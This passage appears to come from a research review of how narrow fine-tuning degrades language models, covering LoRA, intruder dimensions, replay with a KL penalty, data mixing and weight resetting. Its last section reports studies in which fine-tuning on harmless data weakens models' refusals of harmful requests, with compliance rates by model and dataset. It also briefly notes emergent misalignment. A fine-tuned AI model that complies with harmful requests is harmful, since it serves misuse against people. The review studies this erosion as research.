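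DFT did worse than ordinary SFT on both measures, although it had improved IFEval in the Galician experiment. Its weighting rule may explain the result. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the key word of a new fact and 0.5 to ending its answer after one sentence. Under ordinary SFT, the push toward each token is 1 minus its probability, or 0.99 for the fact and 0.5 for the early ending. DFT multiplies each push by the token's probability, which leaves about 0.01 for the fact and 0.25 for the ending, so the model learns to stop early and hardly learns the fact. Reducing the influence of low-probability tokens helps only if those tokens cause the damage, and Ren and colleagues' experiments without extreme updates suggested that most of the change in form has other causes.

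*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with DFT. Because the weights come from the model in training, tokens that start with a high probability gain weight as they become more likely, while others fall further behind. In a medical experiment, taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model raised accuracy to 35.8%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary SFT. Frozen weights stop this feedback, but a fact that the original model gives a probability of 0.01 would keep a weight of 0.01 throughout training.

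## Whether low-rank adapters prevent the loss

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) help test these views against each other. If the damage depends on how freely training can change the weights, LoRA should prevent most of it, because it trains only a small addition to frozen weights. But if the damage comes from the model learning a new default form for answers or a broad trait, a small change may be enough to cause it.

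### What a small rank can change

The rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change a matrix's output, but not the size of the change. An adapter of rank 1 is a product $ba^\top$ of two vectors. For a hidden state $x$, it changes the output by

$$ba^\top x = (a^\top x)\,b$$

The change always points along $b$, and the number $a^\top x$ sets its size. If all prompts share a chat template, training can find an $a$ for which this number is nearly the same on every prompt. The adapter then adds almost the same vector whatever the user asks.

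That could be enough to make a model as terse as those of Shi and colleagues, whose answers shrank from about 340 tokens toward the training answers' length of about 30. Suppose for simplicity that a model is equally likely to end its answer at every token. This probability is 1/340 for the long answers and 1/30 for the short ones. To move from the first to the second, the adapter only has to raise the raw score of the end marker by about 2.5, which requires a single direction.

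Learning facts requires a change that depends on the question, and each of the two training sets in that experiment covers 3,561 groups of facts. A low rank should therefore restrict the learning of facts more than it restricts a shift in form.

### Code and mathematics

The usual argument for LoRA comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B, a base model, on about 110,000 programming examples or 395,000 mathematics examples. They searched for the best learning rate for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, and trained for up to 16 passes through the data. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where guessing would score about 0.33.

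After training on the programming examples, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on these tests and a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 0.509. The LoRA model had also learned less, solving 41.7% of new programming problems after four passes, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. At rank 256, however, LoRA reached 49.8% and still forgot less than full fine-tuning, so learning less can't fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

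In mathematics, LoRA's advantage almost disappeared. After 16 passes, LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.567 on the general tests, compared with 0.559 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also learned faster, solving 64.1% of school mathematics problems after two passes, while LoRA took eight to reach 63.4%. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer a better balance between learning and forgetting for code, but that full fine-tuning can do so for mathematics. Higher LoRA ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

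These results are from 2024, and they provide little evidence about instruction following because the model had no assistant training to lose, the training sets were more than ten times the size of a typical narrow one, and the general tests didn't require a written answer.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for differences in the weights. They applied singular value decomposition to whole weight matrices, whereas Palit and colleagues applied it to weight changes. They then compared the strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions of the original.

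Let $x_i$ be the original directions and $y_j$ a direction in the fine-tuned matrix. The team calls $y_j$ an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. An intruder dimension is therefore unlike every original direction. This is possible even though the original directions together span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them.

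LoRA models had many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of their matrices, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 after mathematics training. A low-rank adapter has to put its whole change into a few directions, which can become some of the strongest in the matrix. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing directions slightly.

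Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy, but LoRA did less damage to the model's ability to predict hidden words in a sample of its original training text. Because accuracy was equivalent, this is better evidence for LoRA than a comparison in which LoRA learned less, though the tasks involved classifying text rather than writing answers.

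The advantage depended on the settings. The team trained rank-8 adapters on one of the tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the task showed no significant relationship with the number of intruder dimensions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose a harmful rate. (The comparison was with a single baseline for full fine-tuning, which a higher rate would probably have made worse too.)

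Rank alone is evidently a poor guide to how much a model will forget, because the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ also mattered. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions and caused more forgetting than adapters with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, despite equivalent accuracy on the new task.

Across the runs at different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. Both tend to grow as training continues, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. The team therefore changed the intruder dimensions directly. If $u_i\sigma_i v_i^\top$ is the strongest intruder term in a fine-tuned matrix, the edited matrix is

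$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,u_i\sigma_i v_i^\top$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\Delta W$ the change from training. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the model as it is, and setting it to 0 removes the term. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When the team instead weakened an original direction of similar strength, forgetting increased.

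The edit is similar to the one Palit and colleagues used to restore old facts after full fine-tuning, but it erased much less of the new learning. In both cases, a large part of the damage was in a few directions, and a low-rank adapter can make that kind of change.

### Less forgetting at the same rank

If the number of trainable weights determined the damage, adapters of equal rank should forget about equally. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, using rank 16 for their main comparison, and measured forgetting on the three tests that Biderman and colleagues had used. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

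$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,0})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is an adapter weight, $\theta_{i,0}$ is its starting value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, computed from squared gradients on a small sample of old tasks, estimates how sensitive the model's old abilities are to that weight. If $F_i$ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 from its starting value adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. The table compares this with a uniform penalty, which treats all weights alike. The team tuned each penalty in two ways, one favoring old abilities and the other favoring new learning.

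| Training at rank 16 | Old tests (%) | New mathematics task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Weighted penalty, favoring old abilities | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Weighted penalty, favoring new learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Uniform penalty, favoring old abilities | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Uniform penalty, favoring new learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The weighted penalty recovered four points on the old tests and lowered the new-task score by 0.8 points, a drop smaller than the variation between repeated runs. So some of the damage from plain LoRA wasn't necessary for learning the new task. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing which weights are sensitive, since the uniform penalty recovered 2.4 points without lowering the new-task score. The sensitivity estimates came from the same three datasets as the old tests, although estimates from one dataset also helped on the other two.

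### Forgetting little by learning little

Pandey trained BERT-base, another small model for classifying text, on four tasks in succession (*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Accuracy on the three earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA at rank 8. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy over all four tasks, 64.5% to 59.5%.

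We can estimate what each method had learned by adding the forgotten points back. Three of the four tasks had time to be forgotten, so average accuracy immediately after training on each task was about

$$64.5 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 19.9 \approx 79\%$$

for full fine-tuning, and 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 ≈ 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the most common label would also score about 60% on these four tests. The adapters may therefore have learned almost nothing that they could forget. A likely reason is that both methods used the same learning rate of 0.00002, whereas LoRA usually needs a higher one. Shi and colleagues, for example, gave it ten times the rate of full fine-tuning.

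Pandey attributes LoRA's result to the frozen weights, which preserve features that all the tasks share. Other results from the same series of runs support this explanation. Training only the final classification layer led to 3.1 points of forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6, but training the model's top layer as well led to 13.2. However, a method that learns little would produce the same pattern.

When Pandey extended the LoRA sequence to six tasks, accuracy at recognizing paraphrases dropped by about 36 points. Paraphrases make up 68% of the sentence pairs in that test, so a model that switched from labeling every pair a paraphrase to labeling none would fall from 68% to 32%, almost exactly the drop Pandey found. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, but it suggests that the adapter changed the label the model defaulted to, and that the model lost no real skill.

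Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession and found that LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, which is the opposite of Pandey's main result. The two methods had started with equal accuracy on the first task. The team merged each adapter into the model before training the next, so intruder dimensions accumulated. They also retrained the classification layer before every test, so a simple change in which labels the model tends to output can't explain the losses.

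### Format compliance

Shi and colleagues measured format compliance directly. Their LoRA runs used rank 16, with the same questions and number of updates as their full fine-tuning. The table shows changes in points, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Measure | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | +5.1 | +15.2 |
| IFEval (format constraints) | −23.9 | −44.9 |
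| HumanEval+ (programming) | −25.5 | −30.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −8.2 | −28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | −7.0 | −36.0 |
| MMLU (option probabilities) | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Scores on the five benchmarks fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA and 28.1 with full fine-tuning, ignoring any gains. LoRA halved the damage but taught the model only a third as many facts. With LoRA, the model lost 2.7 points of general ability for each point gained on new facts, compared with 1.8 for full fine-tuning.

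LoRA also protected some abilities more than others, avoiding about four-fifths of the loss on reasoning puzzles, less than half on IFEval, and only a sixth in programming. It may have done so much better on the puzzles because their prompts include three solved examples that show the form the answer should take. IFEval prompts contain only the instruction, and the typical answer there shrank to about a fifth of its original length after LoRA, compared with a ninth after full fine-tuning.

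The clearest case is SmolLM3 after training on the engineering facts. With LoRA, it gave 44 confirmed correct answers to the 512 test questions, six fewer than before training, yet its correct answers on 120 IFEval prompts fell from 85 to 42. An adapter can evidently severely reduce format compliance without measurably adding the knowledge it was supposed to add. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the damage results from learning the task, but we would expect it if a model needs to change less to adopt the form of the answers than to learn the facts.

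This fits with other results from adapters. LoRA training produced the large changes in label habits that Krishna and colleagues found, and small adapters can also produce emergent misalignment.

### Comparing at equal learning

These results don't show whether LoRA damages format compliance less than full fine-tuning that has learned the same amount. If full fine-tuning lost general ability in proportion to the facts it learned, it would have lost about 9 points by the time it had learned as much as LoRA did, less than LoRA's 13.7. But Wang and colleagues found that models learn the form of the answers first, so full fine-tuning might have done most of its damage before it had taught five points' worth of facts. In that case, LoRA would be the less damaging method.

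By chance, three methods taught Phi-4-mini almost the same number of biomedical facts. The other two, on-policy self-distillation and DFT, train all the weights.

| Method | Facts learned (points) | General loss (points) | IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | 11.1 | 12.6 | −20.0 |
| LoRA | 10.9 | 19.0 | −20.0 |
| DFT | 11.1 | 34.3 | −35.0 |

Among methods that taught the same amount, the general loss varied almost threefold, with LoRA in the middle. Limiting weight changes with LoRA protected IFEval scores no better than changing the source of the training text. For the same model and subject, full fine-tuning taught 26.0 points of facts and lost 35.0 points on IFEval, so DFT did the same damage to format compliance while teaching less than half as much. These results come from only one model and one training set, and the ranking of methods can change. Qwen3,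 also trained on the biomedical facts, learned more and lost less with LoRA than with self-distillation.

Full fine-tuning on answers that the original model had rewritten taught more facts than LoRA in all six combinations and did less general damage in five. Rewriting the training answers therefore helped more here than limiting changes to the weights, which supports the part of the recipe view about the source of the answers.

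How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning can also depend on how learning is measured. Shi and colleagues normally counted an answer as correct if it stated the main fact, but they also tried a stricter standard that required every important detail and allowed no unsupported additions. For SmolLM3 on the biomedical set, LoRA's gain rises from 5.7 to 16.0 points under the stricter standard, and full fine-tuning's gain rises from 20.9 to 30.5. LoRA then loses about 1.0 point of general ability for each point learned, compared with 1.4 for full fine-tuning, whereas under the normal standard LoRA loses more per point. However, the stricter standard partly favors short answers, which have less room for unsupported additions.

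Shi and colleagues used a single, untuned LoRA setting. The adapters might have learned more facts with more updates, and kept more of their format compliance with a lower learning rate. A fair test would train adapters at several ranks and learning rates, save checkpoints throughout both adapter training and full fine-tuning, and compare IFEval scores between checkpoints that have learned the same number of facts. The existing evidence supports only the claim that LoRA can preserve more of a model's other abilities at equal accuracy, as it did in classification and programming. A low rank doesn't by itself protect format compliance.

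## Whether replaying old behavior prevents the loss

Low-rank adapters restrict how the weights can change, but the training objective still has no term for prompts outside the new data. Replay adds one by training the model to reproduce some of its old behavior while it learns the new task. If the model can then learn the task in full and keep its general behavior, learning the task doesn't require losing that behavior. If it can't, the old and new behavior must compete for something in the model, such as storage capacity.

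### How InstructReplay works

Shi and colleagues tested a form of replay, which they call InstructReplay, on the three models that had become terse after training on facts. Before training, the original model answers each of 9,600 general instructions once. InstructReplay takes these instructions from a public collection but doesn't use the collection's own answers. The instructions are split equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation. InstructReplay doesn't filter out the model's mistakes, and it limits answers to 512 tokens, which cut off about 39% of them.

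Each update then uses 32 factual questions with their given answers and 32 instructions with the saved answers. On the factual questions, the model trains with the usual loss, $\mathcal{L}_D$. On the saved answers, the frozen original model and the model in training both process the same text, and a penalty measures how far apart their predictions are at every token. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_D + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)\sim B}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right]$$

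where $B$ contains the instructions $r$ and saved answers $z$, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.25.

For each token $v$, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the trained model's raw score is $p_\theta(v) - p_0(v)$. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.01 to ending a letter after its first sentence, and training on short facts has raised this to 0.40. The derivative for the end marker is then 0.39, so minimizing the divergence lowers that marker's score, and the derivative reaches zero when the two models agree.

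This correction acts only at positions in the saved answers. If $\delta$ is the total change in the weights since the start of training, the average penalty for small changes is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ depends only on how the weights affect predictions at those positions. A weight change that leaves these predictions alone costs nothing, whatever it does to other prompts. New prompts benefit only to the extent that they depend on the weights in a similar way.

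### New facts with little general damage

The replay runs used the same factual questions, learning rate and number of updates (300) as ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows changes in points, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | InstructReplay |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | +15.2 | +15.5 |
| IFEval (format constraints) | −44.9 | −2.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | −36.0 | −0.7 |
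| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | −1.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | −0.2 |
| MMLU (option probabilities) | −0.4 | −1.3 |

With replay, the average decline on the five benchmarks, ignoring any gains, fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. Answers to IFEval prompts kept about 85% of their original length, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. When asked for a letter about voting in all lowercase, the model had written one sentence after ordinary fine-tuning. With replay, it wrote 195 words, all in lowercase.

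SmolLM3 still lost 11 points in programming after training on either subject. The average across models doesn't show this drop because the other two improved. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 4 didn't solve the problem. SmolLM3 lost 5.1 points in general performance after training on the engineering facts, compared with 4.7 at the normal setting. Qwen3 lost a quarter of the new facts and gained almost no further protection.

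The team chose $\lambda$ using two of the six combinations, which could have made the result look better than it was. But the average general loss in the other four was even lower, at 2.1 points. Two further training runs of each combination gave similar results, with an average loss of 2.6 points over all three runs.

### What the model has to replay

Shi and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. In some runs, they applied the KL penalty to the factual answers, or to text that the model generated from a start-of-text marker alone, without a chat template. In others, they replaced the KL penalty with ordinary training on the replayed tokens.

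| Replayed text | Training on it | IFEval (points) | General loss (points) | New facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new factual answers | KL penalty | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted samples | KL penalty | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, dataset's answers | Ordinary SFT | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions, model's own answers | Ordinary SFT | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
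| General instructions, model's own answers | KL penalty | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The penalty's effect depends most on which answers it is applied to. It prevented almost all of the loss in format compliance when applied to the instruction answers, but hardly helped when applied to the factual answers. However, the factual answers contain only about a tenth as many tokens, so the difference could come from the number of tokens as well as the type of prompt.

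The comparison with unprompted samples is cleaner because the team matched the number of tokens sequence by sequence. Unprompted text recovered about two-thirds of the IFEval loss, even though it contained no instructions or chat template. Indirect protection through shared weights can therefore be substantial, but here it still left a 14-point loss that instruction prompts mostly prevented.

Replay also worked better on average with the model's own answers than with the dataset's. With the same instructions and ordinary training in both cases, the average general loss was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's. The dataset's answers did worse in five of the six combinations. In mathematics, models trained on the dataset's answers kept their original answer length but still lost 4.3 points, so preserving length alone is not enough to prevent the loss.

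SmolLM3 did worst, losing 18 points on MMLU after training on the engineering facts and 12 after the biomedical ones. About half of the dataset's academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, and SmolLM3 had started to reproduce it. When Shi and colleagues removed the block and retrained the model, it stopped doing this, but its MMLU score didn't recover and its scores on mathematics and reasoning puzzles fell further. They could not identify the cause.

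Authorship is not the only difference between the two sets of answers. The team cut long dataset answers at 512 tokens and added an end marker, which the model's own cut-off answers lack. The difference also depends partly on the choice of test questions. On a score that subtracts the general loss from the facts learned, InstructReplay clearly beat the dataset's answers in only two combinations, although it was ahead of unprompted samples in four.

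Replacing the KL penalty with ordinary training on the original model's own answers made little difference. If the fine-tuned model and the original both give a token a probability of 0.6, training on a sample of that token raises its score, whereas the KL penalty has no effect. But samples that contain other tokens lower the score, and the changes cancel on average. They cancel only for text that the original model generated, which may explain why the dataset's answers did worse.

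In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of this kind. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed either the model's own unprompted text or public pretraining text from Olmo 3. A KL penalty, which only makes the model predict the replayed text as it did before, almost eliminated forgetting with both. Ordinary training, which teaches the model to write like the replayed text, made forgetting worse than no replay at all when used on the Olmo text.

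A developer might therefore be able to use someone else's answers safely, as long as the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. Shi and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty on the dataset's answers. That test would show whether who wrote the answers or how the model trains on them matters more. The Verilog experiment can't settle this for format compliance either, because Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

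They chose unprompted text because a chat model has learned to predict only the assistant's turns, so it may not be able to produce realistic user prompts. But Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, got 100,000 instructions from Llama 3 70B Instruct by giving it only the marker that opens the user's turn. A developer without a suitable collection of prompts could try this.

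### Mixing in general examples

Many developers simply mix public general examples into the new data. A small share can be enough to preserve an ability if the examples cover it. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025), a small model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81% to 16.5% after training on mathematics alone. It was 83.8% when the training data included one such judgment for every 15 mathematics examples, and 86.2% with equal numbers of each. Accuracy in mathematics was about 12% after all three training runs.

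Guessing between two or three labels would score much higher than 16.5%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels. A few examples of the format may have prevented that. But the added examples came from the same task as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that one general example in 16 would protect abilities that the general examples don't cover.

Larger shares of general data don't guarantee protection either. Thede and colleagues trained LLaMA models on a legal mixture that was half general data, included to preserve earlier abilities, yet the models still lost 13.5% of their instruction following.

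Ding and Wang used even more general data, which made up 83% of a mixture with medical questions. They tried eight public datasets as the general data and compared them with instructions and answers that Llama 3 70B Instruct had generated itself. The IFEval score stayed within two points of the original 81.0 in every case. The score on hard mathematics problems fell from 23.3 to between 15.4 and 22.3 with the public datasets, but only to 23.1 with the model's own text. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found, and the model here is much larger, but both the instructions and the answers differed between the public datasets and the model's own text. Every run included general data and used a learning rate of one millionth, so the stable IFEval scores may owe more to the low rate than to replay.

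*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example of mixing general instruction data into a narrow fine-tuning set. It studied whether models give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. To train this priority into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it used about 3,000 examples in which the two conflicted, such as a developer asking for fewer than two sentences and a user asking for at least four. It added 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, to preserve the model's general ability, and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture for two passes.

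Geng and colleagues used almost seven general examples for each narrow one, which shows that developers take the risk seriously. But they left open whether the model kept its general instruction following, so their study doesn't show that this remedy works. The general examples, from Alpaca, all had the same system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant, while the narrow examples had a requirement in that position. Ren and colleagues found that labeling two tasks differently can keep a model from carrying the answer habits of one into the other, so the added examples might mainly preserve instruction following on prompts that begin with the same system message.

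Replay is also used on much larger models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting a 120-billion-parameter model to Welsh, British culture and terminal work. The developers trained a LoRA adapter on about 116,000 examples, 22% of which came from the original model or its earlier training data. The model's IFEval score rose from 79.9 to 81.0 without written reasoning and stayed at 90.2 with it.

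Smaller pilot runs with a 4-billion-parameter model were less successful. The model's IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without synthetic replay and to 88.2 with it, but its school mathematics score fell by four to five points either way. The developers changed other settings between these runs, so the IFEval difference may not come from replay alone. The final mixture also included instruction-following examples from the original model's training, which could have improved the IFEval score directly.

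Replay can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites from a limited set of demonstrations. Adding general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. In smaller models trained from scratch, mixing in the best share of general data helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much data for the new task. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new kind of data in pretraining, which is often why people fine-tune.

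### Implications for the cause

InstructReplay's success shows that these models had enough capacity for both the facts and their old behavior. By contrast, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on about 17,000 tokens of text per weight, until it had little spare capacity. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A model that had seen just 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English.

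A small factual training set needs very little of a language model's capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at least 6 billion bits for a model with 3 billion weights. One of Shi and colleagues' training sets has roughly 290,000 answer tokens. Even at 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 131,000, those answers would take up about 5 million bits, less than a thousandth of the model's capacity.

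The learning rate alone can't explain the damage either, since it was the same with and without replay. Marek and colleagues found that lowering the rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more updates, while replay let their small models learn quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. This narrows the recipe view, because a high rate is harmful mainly when nothing in the training objective represents the old behavior.

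The results fit the view that the training answers set a new default form for the model's responses. When the training data includes about ten thousand ordinary requests, a model can learn facts from short answers and still write long letters. Replay can't show whether fine-tuning alone would have hidden the old behavior or erased it, because replay keeps training the model on that behavior.

A method that repairs models after training bears more directly on that question. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, reset many of the changed weights to their original values, without using any old or new data. They decided which changes to keep by the score

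$$S = |\Delta W| - \overline{|W|}\,\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W|} = |\Delta W|\left(1 - \frac{\overline{|W|}}{|W|}\right)$$

where $W$ is an original weight, $\Delta W$ its change, and $\overline{|W|}$ the average size of the weights in the same matrix. The score favors large changes to weights that were already larger than average. If the average is 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0005 for a weight of 0.04 but −0.001 for a weight of 0.01.

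They tried this on Llama 3 8B after training it on Winogrande, a task in which a model fills a blank with one of two words. The general score averages results on school mathematics, programming, and two knowledge tests.

| Llama 3 8B | Winogrande (%) | General score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| After full fine-tuning | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| After resetting weights | 82.4 | 61.8 |

The repair recovered nearly all of the general score without losing any of the new learning. The method adds no examples of the old tasks, so the model can't have relearned them. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had left the abilities largely recoverable. But the original weights supply information about the old behavior, and the tests didn't include IFEval. LoRA also did well, with 81.0% on Winogrande and a general score of 61.4%, so this may be an easier case than learning thousands of new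 facts.

### Costs and limits

InstructReplay doubles the number of sequences in each update. The saved answers are also much longer than the factual ones, so the model processes roughly ten times as many replayed answer tokens as new ones. Training on the biomedical facts took between 1.6 and 2.2 GPU-hours per model, about twice as long as training on answers that the original model had rewritten. Generating the saved answers takes more time, but a developer can reuse them for other subjects. Ordinary training on those answers doesn't require running the original model during training, but it leads to a slightly larger general loss.

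For simple mixing, if a share $\rho$ of the updates uses general data, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many updates to cover the same new data. A share of one half therefore doubles the training. Finding a good share can cost far more, because it varies between subjects. As *Finetune Once* (2025) calculates, trying every ratio from one to N general examples per new example means processing

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(1+n)$$

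times the size of the new training set. For ten ratios, that is 65 times.

The controlled evidence for InstructReplay covers only models with three to four billion weights, two factual subjects and 300 updates. Most of the benchmarks also test abilities that the replayed prompts exercise, such as following format constraints, solving math problems and writing programs. Shi and colleagues didn't test long documents or safety behavior, which a penalty on ordinary instructions might not protect. The adapted 120-billion-weight model that Drayson describes completed slightly fewer harmful tasks than the original (73.4% against 78.6% without reasoning), but there was no comparison run, so the difference can't be attributed to replay.

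Replay also preserves the original model's faults. SmolLM3 failed 29% of the IFEval prompts before any fine-tuning, and the KL penalty pulls a model toward its original predictions whether they are good or bad. This does no harm when the aim is to add facts. But if a developer wants to remove a general habit, such as flattering the user, the penalty would counteract the training unless the replayed answers leave that habit out.

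## Why refusals weaken after fine-tuning on harmless data

Narrow training can also weaken a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues first reported in 2023 that this happens even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Refusal helps test the competing explanations because researchers can measure separately whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and whether it acts on the difference. A fine-tuned model that answers a harmful request may no longer distinguish it from a harmless one, or it may still do so and answer anyway.

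Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for both kinds of failure in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained each version on 1,600 harmless examples from one of five datasets, using LoRA adapters for 120 versions and updating all the weights for the other 18.

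### Which training sets weaken refusals

Three of the datasets are instruction-style, meaning they contain varied requests with direct answers. Alpaca and Dolly cover general subjects, and Code-Alpaca covers programming. The other two are task-style. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

After training, each model answered 288 harmful requests. Two language models from different families labeled every answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

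| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
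| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 1 | 79 | 69 | 79 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3 | 47 | 47 | 62 | – | – |

Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. By this rule, Alpaca weakened it in all 24 LoRA runs, Dolly in 21 and Code-Alpaca in 18. The two task-style datasets weakened it in only 3 of 48 runs, all with OLMo 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the same data. Average harmful compliance over the three instruction-style datasets was 76% with full fine-tuning and 44% with LoRA in Llama, and 52% and 27% in Qwen3-8B. The comparison doesn't control for how much each model learned. Chance also plays a large part. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca that differed only in their seeds ended with harmful compliance of 10%, 13% and 36%.

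### Specialized models and misread answers

The MedQA results suggest that a developer can adapt a model to a profession without making it much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found something similar after training LoRA adapters on medical, legal and financial data. One of the three small models refused nothing even before training, so only the other two are informative. The share of harmful requests those two failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase, from 1.5% to 11.8%, was in Gemma-2 2B after medical training. The training examples had a different prompt layout from the chat templates in the safety test. This may have limited the loss of refusals, much as changing the labels around an answer did in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

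An earlier version of the same study reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 13% of requests before fine-tuning on legal data and 70% after. But the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the fine-tuned model often wrote a curly one, so the program missed those refusals. With the error corrected, the rate rose only from 8.5% to 10.2%.

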